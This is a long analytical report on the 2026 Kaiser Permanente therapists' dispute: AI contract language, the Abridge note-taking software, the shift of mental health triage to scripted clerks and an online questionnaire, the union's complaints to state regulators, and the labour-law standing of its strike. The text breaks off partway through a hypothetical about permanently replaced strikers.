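Kaiser had a reason to be careful about the proposal. In a message to staff, "cannot" describes what the software is able to do, but an arbitrator could read the same word in a contract as "may not". That would turn a reassurance into something close to the ban that Kaiser was trying to avoid. Kaiser said on 2 April that it was considering the proposal. According to Kaiser Permanente (2026), it later offered a joint AI committee instead, and the union had rejected that offer by June.

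### The software that records therapy sessions

KQED reported that Kaiser had no AI therapist in early 2026. The AI tool its therapists were most likely to use was Abridge, a note-taking program made by a company of the same name. Kaiser announced it in August 2024 for its hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. The program records and transcribes the entire appointment, then drafts the clinician's note. Kaiser Permanente (2024) presented it as a way to reduce doctors' documentation work.

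Kaiser researchers found that AI scribes saved providers in Northern California more than 15,700 hours of documentation in a year, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. That is roughly the yearly hours of eight full-time workers, so the average saving was probably small if thousands of clinicians used the software. Some therapists still like it. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, told Proof News that the draft notes were "pretty darn good" and that the transcripts helped her finish her notes after a busy day.

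Other therapists object to having a recording at all. A therapy session lasts nearly an hour and may cover trauma, family conflict or thoughts of suicide, so a leak could do more harm than one from a visit about a rash. The therapists also expect patients who know software is recording them to hold back, which matters because therapy depends on candour more than most medicine does. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), Marcucci-Morris said recording changes a patient's demeanour, though this is a clinician's judgement and not a measured effect.

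In response to privacy concerns, Kaiser says that clinicians must get the patient's consent, that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days, and that its handling of the data complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It also says patient data is not used to train AI models. Abridge's general privacy policy allows the company to use conversations to develop products after removing identifying details, so this last assurance depends on Kaiser's own arrangements with Abridge. Marcucci-Morris said managers refused to show the bargaining committee proof of the safeguards and told its members that technical experts had vetted the software. Whelan would like Kaiser to destroy each recording as soon as she finishes the note.

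The southern clause has not settled such questions for the therapists it covers. Ligia Pacheco, a Kaiser social worker in Southern California, told The Markup that Kaiser also refused to explain further when she asked. Article 29 requires notice before Kaiser introduces or modifies a technology, but Kaiser had announced Abridge about nine months before the two sides signed the contract.

Kaiser says Abridge is optional for clinicians and patients. The therapists mostly accept that this is the rule but doubt that it will last or that the choice is always free in practice. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward, represents colleagues under investigation for late notes. She said managers frequently recommend Abridge in investigation meetings as a way to save time and avoid further discipline, which she called coercive. A manager might see this advice as help for someone who has fallen behind, but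 it is hard to call a tool fully voluntary when an employee hears about it during a disciplinary investigation.

Patients may feel a milder form of this pressure. Marcucci-Morris said clinicians often tell patients that the program reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, so a patient may feel guilty about refusing. Pacheco said that at one of her own appointments, the doctor told her the program would be on rather than asking her permission. The doctor stopped the recording when she objected, but she noticed the doctor's discomfort and later changed doctors.

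The remaining objection is about workload. Two therapists told Proof News they feared Kaiser would use the time saved to justify increasing their caseloads. April Dembosky, KQED's health correspondent, said Kaiser was enthusiastic about the program because it would free clinicians to see more patients in a day. Kaiser says the program lets clinicians spend more time focused on patients, which could mean more time with each patient or more appointments.

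### A test case: faster notes and more appointments

Suppose Kaiser introduces a tool that halves the time therapists spend writing notes, and then gives them more appointments. In the expired northern contract's example, a therapist has 30.4 hours a week for patients and 7.6 for indirect patient care. If therapists spend half of that indirect time on notes, the tool frees 1.9 hours a week.

Kaiser could not turn all of the saved time into appointments without cutting into other work, because each new appointment brings its own notes, messages and phone calls. The therapist could see patients for up to 32 hours, 1.6 more than before, and still have as much time per appointment for everything except notes. Across 1,000 therapists, the additional hours would match the work of about 53 more. Kaiser might decide not to hire those 53, though no one would lose a job.

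Under the southern wording, Kaiser would have to notify the union before introducing the tool and take it to the joint committee if the union asked. The AI clause would probably not stop the extra appointments, because the tool helps therapists with their notes without replacing any of them. Article 30 does limit the appointments, by giving full-time therapists seven hours a week for other work and barring managers from booking patients into five of those hours. A southern manager could therefore book patients into up to two of the seven hours, with or without the new tool.

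By Kaiser's account, its September offer would require it to tell clinicians about the tool and discuss it with them. Managers could then add the appointments unless a workload rule prevented it, but Kaiser was also trying to remove the workload rules. According to the union's February comparison, Kaiser wanted to let managers book patients into indirect time, end separate preparation time for groups, and move required training and case consultation into the remaining indirect hours. NUHW said Kaiser's negotiators confirmed at the 25 March session that managers would have full freedom to book this time. The union estimated that therapists could end up with seven or eight patients a day. With hour-long appointments, that would be 35 to 40 hours a week, adding far more work than the tool would offset.

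If the union's technology proposal followed the southern wording, it would also allow the tool after notice and discussion. But the union's workload proposal kept the existing formula for protected time and let therapists decide when to use that time. The therapist in the example would therefore keep the 1.9 hours, and Kaiser could fill them only with the therapist's consent or after new negotiations with the union.

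Kaiser's complaint about restrictive language is strongest here. Fixing the figure at 20 percent means assuming that notes take as long as they did in 2022. If software halved that time, it would be fair to give some of the time saved to patients waiting for a first appointment, but the union's proposal did not guarantee them any. Kaiser's proposals, however, would have let managers decide how much time to take, even if the software saved less than Kaiser hoped. A clause reopening talks on the percentage once both sides had measured the time saved would have addressed this problem more directly than any sentence about replacing therapists.

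## The change in how mental health patients are screened

Until late 2023, people who called Kaiser in Northern California about a new mental health problem normally spoke first to a licensed therapist. According to NUHW, most of them now answer scripted questions from a telephone clerk or fill in the E-visit questionnaire online. The union based its unfair labor practice charge on this change and often cited it as proof that AI was already doing therapists' work. The union has fairly strong evidence that unlicensed staff and software now direct patients to care, but weak evidence that the software is AI.

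### Triage by licensed therapists

NUHW (2025) described the old system in a complaint to the DMHC dated 17 July 2025, nine days after the contract talks opened. Kaiser employed dedicated triage therapists in larger areas, while therapists in smaller areas combined telephone triage with psychiatric work in hospital emergency rooms. Therapists new to triage spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague, who then listened to their calls. They generally needed about a year to become fully competent.

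A screening call usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist took a short history, checked whether the caller might harm themselves or someone else, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. Patients in crisis went to the emergency room. Those at risk but not in crisis got an urgent appointment within 48 hours, and the rest got a routine one within 10 business days. The therapist could also refer the caller to addiction medicine or an outside provider.

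This system's main advantage was that the therapist could depart from the standard questions. A caller's tone or pace of speech might prompt further questions, and parents might mention a child's lost friendships or poor sleep only when asked. But the calls took up a lot of therapists' time. At 12.5 minutes each, a thousand calls take about 208 hours, roughly the weekly patient hours of seven full-time therapists under the expired contract.

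### Telephone staff with a script

The union says Kaiser began routing new patients' calls to a central "One Mental Health" line in January 2024. Telephone service representatives, who work from home and need only a high school diploma, answer the calls and typically finish each one in under three minutes.

NUHW's complaint includes photographs of the scripts used to screen callers, which contain one to four questions depending on the answers. The first question for adults is whether they have had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, now or in the last five days. Callers who mention anxiety or depression get further questions about the past two weeks, taken from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question test for depression. Another script has questions for parents about a child's self-harm, violence towards others and possible abuse.

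Representatives follow a script and must immediately transfer anyone who reports thoughts of harming themselves or others to a Regional Triage Center, where licensed therapists still do the triage. For other callers, the representative books a first assessment or refers them elsewhere, such as to an outside therapy company or to ADAPT, Kaiser's time-limited programme for depression and anxiety. Clinicians also still assess new patients who walk into a clinic.

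Kaiser expanded the representatives' role in 2025. They began taking returning patients' calls in February and booking urgent appointments in April. A manager in Oakland told staff that representatives could book these appointments for patients who said they felt worse or asked for an urgent visit. Those patients get an appointment within two days, but no clinician checks whether they can safely wait that long.

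Kaiser Permanente presents the new arrangements as an improvement. In its *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026), submitted under the state settlement, Kaiser said it had redesigned the "front door" to care in Northern California so that patients went through fewer steps before treatment. They now have a single phone number and can book a first appointment online. These changes would help someone who might otherwise give up after being passed between departments. Kaiser's evidence of what patients wanted included a survey sent to 380,000 current and former members, of whom fewer than 2 percent responded.

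According to a second complaint, which NUHW (2026) filed on 20 July 2026, the E-visit began in late 2023 and the telephone system in January 2024. *Kaiser Permanente patients seeking mental health care throughout California are being triaged*, NUHW's July 2025 press release on its first complaint, dated the change to 2024 because that complaint concerned only the telephones. Clinicians quoted in CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) were describing both systems and said the change began in 2023. Kaiser has not published dates, but it lists the redesign among changes made since it signed the settlement in October 2023.

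### The E-visit questionnaire

Patients reach the E-visit through Kaiser's website, where "Anxiety and Depression" appears in a list of symptoms. On the first page, Kaiser warns that the service is for non-urgent concerns and tells people with thoughts of self-harm, extreme mood changes or psychotic symptoms to call their local mental health clinic. Those who continue answer up to fifteen questions about how often various problems have bothered them over the past two weeks. Eight come from the PHQ-9 and seven from the GAD-7, a similar test for anxiety.

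Kaiser leaves out the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers often omit it from surveys, where nobody is available to help a person who answers yes. Without this question in a triage tool, suicidal patients must notice the warning on the first page and make a phone call, which some will not do.

For its second complaint, NUHW gathered screenshots from four E-visits that members completed between April and June 2026, each with a different level of symptoms. The highest possible scores are 24 for depression and 21 for anxiety.

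| Depression score | Anxiety score | What the E-visit offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps, health classes, or contacting the local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

The last result is the most worrying, because the user gave the most severe answer to every question and received links for booking therapy, with no guidance on how soon to be seen. The middle two results are also odd, because a patient near the top of the moderate range got the same offer as one with mild symptoms. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes Meru's programme as twelve weeks of videos and activities in an app, with up to four remote sessions with a licensed therapist.

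NUHW overstated the result when it said the E-visit "denied therapy" to the user with the lowest scores, since the page also suggested contacting the local clinic. Some earlier users covered by the federal settlement received no such contact details, so Kaiser may have added this suggestion recently.

### Why an algorithm is not necessarily AI

After the March strike, NUHW wrote that "a form of artificial intelligence" was making decisions for patients who used the online questionnaire. In its July complaint, the union usually called the E-visit an automated algorithm, which is a safer description because the term is broader. An algorithm is any set procedure for getting from an input to a result, including the telephone script, which a clerk could follow on paper. AI now usually means software that has learned its behaviour from data, such as a chatbot.

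The four E-visits are consistent with a simple program that adds up the answers, compares the totals with fixed thresholds and displays the matching page. Such a program needs no machine learning. Four examples cannot prove that Kaiser's tool works this way, and Kaiser has disclosed little about it. Spokesperson Lena Howland told CalMatters that the E-visit "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity" but gave no details of the technology. Her statement leaves open whether the tool uses AI for anything else.

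Kaiser was more definite about a different tool in Southern California. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) reports the union's allegation that clerks typed patients' answers into software from the company Lucet, which scored the severity of their condition. A Kaiser spokesperson, Kathleen Campini Chambers, told Anderson (2025), in *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks*, that the screening tool used neither AI nor large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Lucet said it did not use generative AI or large language models for clinical decisions. Romeo also cites Kaiser material, supplied by NUHW, that describes an intake system with "built-in logic and algorithm". Fixed rules are therefore the most likely explanation for the E-visit too, though only Kaiser can confirm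 this.

A regulator could check a fixed questionnaire by reading its rules and testing each threshold, because the same answers always lead to the same referral. A system that has learned from data can fail in ways its makers did not foresee, and checking it takes many more test cases.

On 4 March 2026, Kaiser Permanente told its clinicians that AI "does not replace human assessment, and it does not make care decisions". That can be true even if a questionnaire without AI now does part of a triage clinician's job. Carolyn Staehle, a Kaiser therapist in San Francisco, made a similar point after the strike, saying that whatever Kaiser called the technology, "it's not a human being" making the decisions.

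Chambers went further in August 2026, telling Romeo that licensed clinicians make all decisions about assessment, triage and treatment. This is hard to reconcile with the timestamps on the E-visit screenshots, which show that referrals appeared within seconds. A clinician might review the answers later, but could not have reviewed them before the patient saw the recommendation. Kaiser's statement is true only if choosing between a self-care app and a therapist does not count as triage.

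NUHW also accused Kaiser of contradicting its own description of E-visits. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research has written that a health care professional reviews the patient's answers and that the patient receives a reply within four hours. But *Kaiser Permanente grows e-visits*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that this description accompanied a study of E-visits for urinary tract infections, allergies, acne and travel advice. The mental health version probably works differently. The study also found that E-visit patients needed about as much follow-up care as others, but this finding cannot be applied to mental health E-visits because the study did not cover them.

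### The two complaints to the state regulator

The July 2025 complaint relies mainly on a California law that requires health plans to offer telephone triage at all hours by a doctor, nurse or other qualified professional. Under that law, an unlicensed worker may ask questions on a professional's behalf, but may not use the answers to assess the patient or decide when the patient needs to see a professional. NUHW also accused the representatives of practising psychology and related professions without a licence.

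The union submitted the scripts, which whistleblowers supplied after Kaiser refused to hand them over, along with a chart of how Kaiser routes calls, the Oakland manager's message, and therapists' reports of mistakes. It asked DMHC to order Kaiser to stop and to impose large fines on the company.

Kaiser had already answered a similar complaint that NUHW filed in April 2025 about Southern California. Chambers told Anderson that the allegations were "simply false" and that clerks did only administrative work. She said they used the screening questions to direct patients to "the most suitable and efficient type of appointment". Kaiser added in July 2026 that its clerks are trained to pass emergencies to clinical staff, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026).

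The law's exception seems to cover a representative who transfers a suicidal caller to a therapist. It less clearly covers one who books a routine appointment, because the representative is then using the caller's answers to determine that the caller can wait up to ten business days. The law defines triage as an assessment made by communicating with a qualified professional, so it may not be enough for Kaiser to reply that the clerk only follows a script that determines the choice. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that a licensed professional must decide what level of care a patient needs. Romeo's article appeared in Capital & Main, which discloses that NUHW is one of its funders.

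NUHW sent its July 2026 complaint to both DMHC and the US Department of Labor. The union argued that the same triage rules apply to the E-visit, and it also cited a law that bars health plans from letting an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers ordinary algorithms, so the union does not have to prove that the E-visit uses AI.

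NUHW has to show that the E-visit performs utilization review, the process by which a health plan decides whether to approve care. Utilization review usually starts with a request from a provider, and an E-visit user may not have one yet. NUHW argues that the result still works as an approval or a refusal, because members cannot get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser. This argument is reasonable but less straightforward than the union's case against the telephone system.

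Kaiser says that the E-visit is "an additional path to getting care" and that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. This helps Kaiser rebut the claim that software blocks patients from therapy. But the person who answers may well be one of the unlicensed representatives, so the defence depends partly on the system challenged in the first complaint.

The union also objected to Kaiser's reliance on scores. State law and the federal settlement both require broader criteria for deciding a patient's level of care. The four referrals seem to follow the scores closely, but Kaiser could say that a clinician makes the real decision at the first appointment.

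DMHC has been slow to reach a conclusion. Its spokesperson told KQED (2026) in March that the department was investigating the union's complaint about triage by unlicensed staff. In July it told CalMatters that it was also investigating the E-visit complaint, the first it had received from a union about a health plan's use of algorithms or AI in behavioural health. It said the details were confidential. A year after filing its first complaint, NUHW still described the practices it had reported as "unaddressed".

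DMHC's February 2025 follow-up to its 2022 survey found that Kaiser had not corrected 19 of 20 deficiencies, including too little oversight to ensure that patients received proper suicide risk screening. NUHW later told DMHC that the department had cited Kaiser for the "precise violation" found in the E-visit. This overstates the finding, which was about Kaiser's general oversight. NUHW had conceded in *Therapists say system routinely results in patients at risk of suicide* (2025) that the state had not directly cited Kaiser for using clerks and algorithms in triage.

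### The evidence of harm

A therapist's written report from March 2025 is the most detailed evidence that the new system has put patients in danger. A new patient had taken an overdose and called Kaiser about a week later. According to NUHW, the representative asked whether she had had thoughts of self-harm in the last five days and booked a routine appointment when she said no. The patient had active suicidal thoughts when the therapist finally saw her, and the therapist had her taken to hospital on an involuntary hold.

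The therapist reported this to managers months before the union's complaint, which makes the account more credible. A licensed clinician would very probably have asked about earlier suicide attempts. But the script was at least as much to blame as the clerk, and Kaiser could fix that gap by changing the script to cover a longer period.

NUHW said therapists had reported more than 70 bad outcomes between January and July 2025. In some cases, representatives missed a patient's addiction and booked ordinary therapy. In others, they sent seriously ill patients to outside providers, who sent them back to Kaiser. The union also said the system handled thousands of patients a week. Even at 2,000 a week, that would be about 56,000 patients over the period, or one reported case for every 800. The true error rate could be much higher, because therapists report only some of the mistakes they see. The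 rate could also be no worse than before, since nobody has published a count of the errors licensed triage clinicians made.

Therapists interviewed in 2026 described similar problems. Leemore Federman, who works in San Leandro, told KQED that she was seeing acutely ill patients who had waited a month. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic pain programme, told Romeo that the system often dismissed her referrals of seriously ill patients until she phoned a person. Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, said that on a typical day up to a third of her nearly two dozen calls came from patients who had struggled to get the right care.

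Khalsa's figure would probably have risen even if the new system made no more mistakes than the old one. Simple cases no longer reach her, so difficult and misdirected ones make up more of her work. This change in case mix has less effect on the account of Ilana Marcucci-Morris, who sees patients about two weeks after their screening. She told CalMatters that their symptoms had become much more serious. If triage had worked, the urgent cases should not have been on her routine schedule. Both women support the union's case, but their accounts are consistent with the known gaps in the script.

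Kaiser told DMHC that from December 2024 to December 2025 it met or exceeded the state's requirements for timely first, follow-up and urgent appointments. This is useful evidence about waiting times, but it cannot show whether patients were correctly classified as urgent or routine. If a representative wrongly books a suicidal patient for a routine visit and Kaiser provides it on the ninth business day, the visit counts as timely. A better measure would be the share of patients booked as routine whom therapists found to need urgent care at the first appointment, before and after January 2024, but neither side has published it.

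The best-known figure on staffing also comes from Khalsa, who said in Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) that Walnut Creek's triage team had fallen from nine clinicians to three. KQED and Romeo reported the same decline, also citing her. The figure is good evidence that Kaiser moved triage work away from therapists at one clinic. It does not show that the six others lost their jobs, because Kaiser may have given them different work or left vacancies unfilled, and it does not directly measure patients' health.

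NUHW's claim that "studies show A.I. underestimates the severity of medical emergencies" adds little. The union did not name the studies or the systems they tested. If it meant tests of chatbots, they would be of little use in judging a questionnaire that probably adds up scores, and of no use in judging clerks reading a script.

The questionnaire's own weaknesses are better reasons for concern. Marcucci-Morris pointed out that people with depression often play down their symptoms, and the E-visit relies only on their answers. It also screens only for depression and anxiety. Khalsa gave the example of a patient who cannot sleep because of a manic episode and ends up with an app offering sleep advice. The E-visit covers sleep, but none of its fifteen questions would distinguish mania from ordinary insomnia.

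## The unfair labor practice charge and what it changes in law

NUHW based its strike on a charge that Kaiser had overhauled triage "unilaterally", which in labour law means without first bargaining over the change. The charge depends on whether Kaiser had a duty to bargain and ignored it, not on whether the new screening system is safe. Ignoring that duty would be illegal even if patients are better off, and the charge fails if there was no such duty, whatever the state decides about telephone clerks. NUHW does not have to prove that any of the software is AI.

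The charge also affected the risk the clinicians took by striking. An employer may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or other contract terms, but not if its own unfair labor practice (ULP) helped cause the strike. NUHW called the March walkout a ULP strike.

### The search for a docket

NUHW has said little publicly about the charge. Its *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026), a February press release, says members voted to strike based on a charge that Kaiser had changed triage unilaterally. The release gives no case number or filing date, but voting began in late January, so the union had probably filed by then. KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike* mentions an "unfair labor practices complaint" in which NUHW described how licensed professionals used to screen callers.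 KTVU may be describing the charge, but NUHW gave the same history in its complaint to the state, and the broadcaster could have confused the two.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) keeps a public docket for each charge, listing the parties, the type of allegation and the documents. No docket can be confidently tied to the strike. The closest candidate is the NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2023), a charge NUHW filed on 31 July 2023. It alleges a unilateral change or a breach of the contract, and was still open in January 2026. But NUHW says Kaiser did not begin to change triage until late 2023, so although the charge might concern an early version of the new system, it is more likely about something else.

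The other candidate charges have the wrong date or the wrong parties. The NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2026) records a charge that NUHW filed on 1 May 2026, six weeks after the strike, alleging unilateral changes and bad-faith bargaining. Kaiser Permanente told staff that talks stopped for about a month before 4 June, so that charge may be about the negotiations. NUHW filed another charge on 5 March, the day after it announced the strike, but the NLRB's *Kaiser Foundation Hospitals; Southern California Permanente Medical Group (Regional)* (2026) shows that it concerns Southern California. The NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group* (2025) has the right employer and type of allegation, but UNAC/UHCP, the nurses' and health professionals' union, filed the charge.

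Another docket may well exist, because charges against Kaiser appear under several company names and at more than one regional office. Without it, outsiders cannot tell exactly what NUHW alleged or whether the Board's staff thought the allegation had merit. Kaiser's legal answer is also unknown. In its message two days before the strike, Kaiser disputed the union's claims about AI and layoffs but did not mention the charge. Kaiser could raise the defences discussed below, but it may not have raised all of them.

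### Why Kaiser may have had to bargain over triage

Section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to refuse to bargain with its workers' union. In *NLRB v. Katz*, the Supreme Court held that a company violated this section by changing its sick leave and granting raises while it was still negotiating over both. The Court did not require proof that the company was negotiating in bad faith. NUHW therefore does not need to show why Kaiser changed triage.

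The union must show that triage by therapists was an existing working condition and that Kaiser changed it significantly, which should be fairly easy. Under the expired contract, managers subtracted triage duty when calculating therapists' preparation time, so both sides treated it as part of the job. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland social worker on the bargaining committee, said Kaiser had reassigned her from triage to other duties. *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern* (Chatterjee, 2026) dates the start of that change to May 2025. Carolyn Staehle, who used to do triage in San Francisco, told Bechtel that she now works as a crisis therapist. Kaiser could answer that neither woman lost her job, and there is no sign that either lost pay. Those facts would reduce any back pay, but a change of duties can be significant without a layoff.

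Kaiser made the first changes in the middle of a contract, whereas the employer in *Katz* was negotiating a new one, but the duty to bargain still applies. An employer needs the union's consent to change a term in the contract, and it must bargain before changing a working condition that the contract leaves open. The Board lists both kinds of allegation under one category on its dockets. If NUHW argued that the contract reserved triage for therapists, Kaiser could win by showing that it had reasonably read the contract otherwise. The claim that Kaiser failed to bargain does not depend on the contract containing such a promise.

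It is less certain that Kaiser had to bargain over triage. The Act requires bargaining over wages, hours and working conditions, but not over every business decision that affects them. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to end that part of its business, but did have to bargain over the effects on the workers.

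The telephone system looks more like *Fibreboard*, because Kaiser kept screening patients but gave the calls to other, lower-paid employees. The Board has also required bargaining over such transfers within a company. In 2001 it ruled against Regal Cinemas for giving projectionists' work to managers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Kaiser's best argument is that it redesigned how patients enter care, with one phone number and online booking, and that a health plan has to be able to make such decisions without a union's approval. This argument is stronger for the E-visit, which patients fill in themselves, than for the telephone line.

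Kaiser might also deny that any triage work moved. Its spokesperson had already told Healthcare Brew (2025) that clerks do not "conduct clinical triage". This is a natural defence against the accusation of unlicensed practice, but it would help less before the Board, because if clerks now take calls that therapists used to take, work has moved even if Kaiser doesn't call it triage.

A recent case suggests that health care employers cannot always justify their decisions by citing business strategy. Eleanor Laws, an administrative law judge at the NLRB, heard the case, which was against two affiliated medical groups that had dismissed ten unionised doctors during negotiations for a first contract. *Centers for Family Medicine, GP & Healthcare Partners Medical Group, P.C* (2026), a summary by the law firm Buchalter, reports that the employers defended the dismissals as part of a move towards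 managed care and so management's decision to make. The judge found a violation. The case is only loosely comparable to Kaiser's because dismissal is a much greater change than reassignment, and a judge's decision does not bind the Board in other cases. But the employers' argument was close to the one Kaiser would probably make.

Even if Kaiser could make the decision alone, it would normally have had to bargain over the effects. These could include which therapists moved to other work, what training they got, and how Kaiser adjusted schedules if sicker patients began arriving at routine appointments. Winning only on this point would be a narrower victory for NUHW, because Kaiser could keep the new system.

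### Waiver, the six-month limit and arbitration

Kaiser could argue that the union had already given up its right to bargain over triage. Unions usually do this through a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer may make alone. The Board has changed its position on how specific the clause must be. In 2019 it began asking only whether the employer's action fell within the general scope of the contract. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, in December 2024, it returned to an older test that requires the union's waiver to be "clear and unmistakable".

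Suppose a contract allowed Kaiser to "assign work and determine methods of operation". Under the 2019 test, this clause would probably let Kaiser move triage calls to other staff. It probably would not under the stricter test, because it mentions neither triage nor giving therapists' work to people outside the union. Kaiser began the change in January 2024, when the 2019 test was in force, but the Board usually applies its current rule to pending cases.

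The stricter test was very probably still the rule when the clinicians struck. The Board needs three members for a quorum, and it lacked one for most of 2025, until the Senate confirmed two more members that December. It had three members in July 2026, when it decided a dispute over union recognition in *Renal Treatment Centers—California, Inc. d/b/a DaVita Concord Dialysis Center* (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026). By custom the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes, and David Prouty had voted for the stricter test. His term was due to end in August 2026, which would leave the Board without a quorum again unless the Senate filled the seat. Regional offices can investigate charges with or without a quorum. Kaiser could appeal any Board order against it to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which has long preferred the looser test.

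Kaiser's bargaining proposal gives NUHW an argument. NUHW described Kaiser's demand for sole discretion over its models of care as new. If the old contract had clearly given Kaiser that power, Kaiser would have had less reason to ask for it. Kaiser could reply that employers often seek clearer wording for rights they already have, but that reply could weaken its case because it has to prove a clear waiver.

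A union can also waive its right to bargain by not asking to. In its July 2025 press release, NUHW said it had tried to raise concerns about the new triage system since Kaiser introduced it the year before, and that Kaiser had refused to discuss them. This helps the union argue that it did not waive its right, but it creates a serious problem with timing.

Under section 10(b) of the Act, a union must file a charge within six months of when it clearly knew or should have known about the violation. NUHW has said it knew about the new system in 2024. If it learned of the telephone line when the line opened in January 2024, it had until about July to file. Each of Kaiser's later steps would have started a new six-month period if it was a real change rather than the continued operation of the system. The clerks took over returning patients' calls in February 2025, so the period for that change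 ended in August. The period ended in October for urgent bookings and in November for a reassignment made in May. If NUHW filed only when strike voting began in late January 2026, it was too late to challenge any of these steps and could complain only about changes made after late July 2025.

NUHW may have filed in time, in 2024 or 2025. If so, the case was probably on hold, most likely because of arbitration. The Board often defers a charge, meaning it sets the charge aside, when an arbitrator can settle the dispute under the contract. A *Dubo* deferral applies when the union has already filed a grievance, and a *Collyer* deferral applies when the employer agrees to arbitrate. NUHW was already challenging the triage system in a pending arbitration. The contract's expiry would not necessarily have ended the arbitration, because Kaiser made the known changes while the contract was in force.

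The Board has deferred at least three of NUHW's earlier unilateral-change charges against The Permanente Medical Group. The NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region, Sacramento and Roseville* (2021) concerns mental health services. The Board deferred that charge after two months, and NUHW withdrew it in September 2025, four years after filing it. The Board deferred the charge in the NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group, Inc* (2022) in January 2023 and dismissed it 32 months later. It also deferred the July 2023 charge, sent a dismissal letter on 17 September 2025 and revoked the letter the next day. Deferrals have continued, and the NLRB's *Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (2026) records that the Oakland office deferred an individual employee's charge in May 2026.

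Both likely timings of the charge present a problem for NUHW. An early charge would have met the deadline but was probably on hold pending the arbitration. A recent charge would have been more active but could cover only the latest changes, unless NUHW was complaining about something new, such as a fresh refusal to provide information. Kaiser would have to raise the deadline as a defence, but its lawyers would be unlikely to miss it.

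### ULP strikes and economic strikes

The difference between the two kinds of strike goes back to *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph* (1938). When telegraph operators in San Francisco went on strike, the company brought in staff from other cities. Some replacements wanted to stay, and the company refused to take back five strikers who had been active in the union. The Supreme Court ruled for the five because the company had singled them out for their union activity. But the Court also said that an employer "guilty of no act denounced by the statute" could fill strikers' jobs and did not have to dismiss the replacements afterwards. Later cases decided what happens when the employer has committed such an act.

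| | ULP strike | Economic strike |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer's violation of the Act, at least in part | Pay or other terms, with no violation contributing |
| May the employer dismiss workers for striking? | No | No |
| May it hire permanent replacements? | No | Yes |
| When strikers offer to return unconditionally | They get their jobs back, even if replacements have to leave | They get their jobs back unless permanent replacements hold them, and otherwise have priority for suitable vacancies |
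| Does it owe pay for the days on strike? | No | No |

An employer may take a few days to bring ULP strikers back. When UNAC/UHCP ended its own ULP strike at Kaiser in February 2026, it told members that Kaiser had up to five days and might face penalties if it took longer. The penalty is usually back pay, which accrues after the fifth day. Strikers of either kind can lose their protection through serious misconduct, such as violence.

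A strike counts as an unfair labor practice strike only if the employer actually committed an unfair labor practice and that violation helped cause the strike. The union's label for the strike, or its sincere belief that the employer broke the law, is not enough. The violation need not be the only or main cause. The Board looks at what workers knew and discussed before they walked out, including statements at the strike vote. A union that discovers an old violation a week after a strike cannot claim it as a cause.

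### A triage charge and a strike about AI

Headlines presented the strike as a dispute about AI. Insurance Journal reported that the clinicians were striking over concerns that Kaiser was replacing therapists with AI, and quoted Emma Olsen, the Vallejo union steward, on the loss of time for notes and messages. At the Oakland rally, Matt Hannan, a psychologist on the bargaining committee, complained that Kaiser would not agree to language protecting jobs from AI. AI language and preparation time are ordinary contract demands, and a strike over these alone would be an economic strike.

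But the clinicians could strike over both these things and triage, and there is strong evidence that triage was one of their reasons. NUHW named the charge when it announced the vote result, more than three weeks before the strike. KQED's *Kaiser therapists take key step toward 1-day strike* describes the new triage system as the union's "top complaint". The day after the walkout, Marcucci-Morris told Chatterjee that "part of" the ULP strike was about the erosion of licensed triage. If Kaiser's change was illegal, a partial motive would be enough for the Board to treat the walkout as a ULP strike.

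In *Kaiser therapists authorize unfair labor practice strike* (2026), NUHW also said that the move to replace therapists with AI in triage "foreshadowed" Kaiser's position in the negotiations. It is doubtful that the triage system used AI, since the telephone clerks read from a script and the E-visit is probably a fixed questionnaire. But the claim makes sense as an account of the clinicians' motives, because they had seen Kaiser take one task away from licensed staff, and Kaiser was now refusing to say in the contract that technology was not meant to replace them.

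The charge was about whether the old contract allowed Kaiser to change triage without bargaining. If the union had accepted Kaiser's wording on models of care, the new contract would probably have allowed Kaiser to make its next change to triage without bargaining.

### If the Board upholds, dismisses or defers the charge

To see what the charge could change for the strikers, suppose that Kaiser had permanently replaced ten of them on 18 March.

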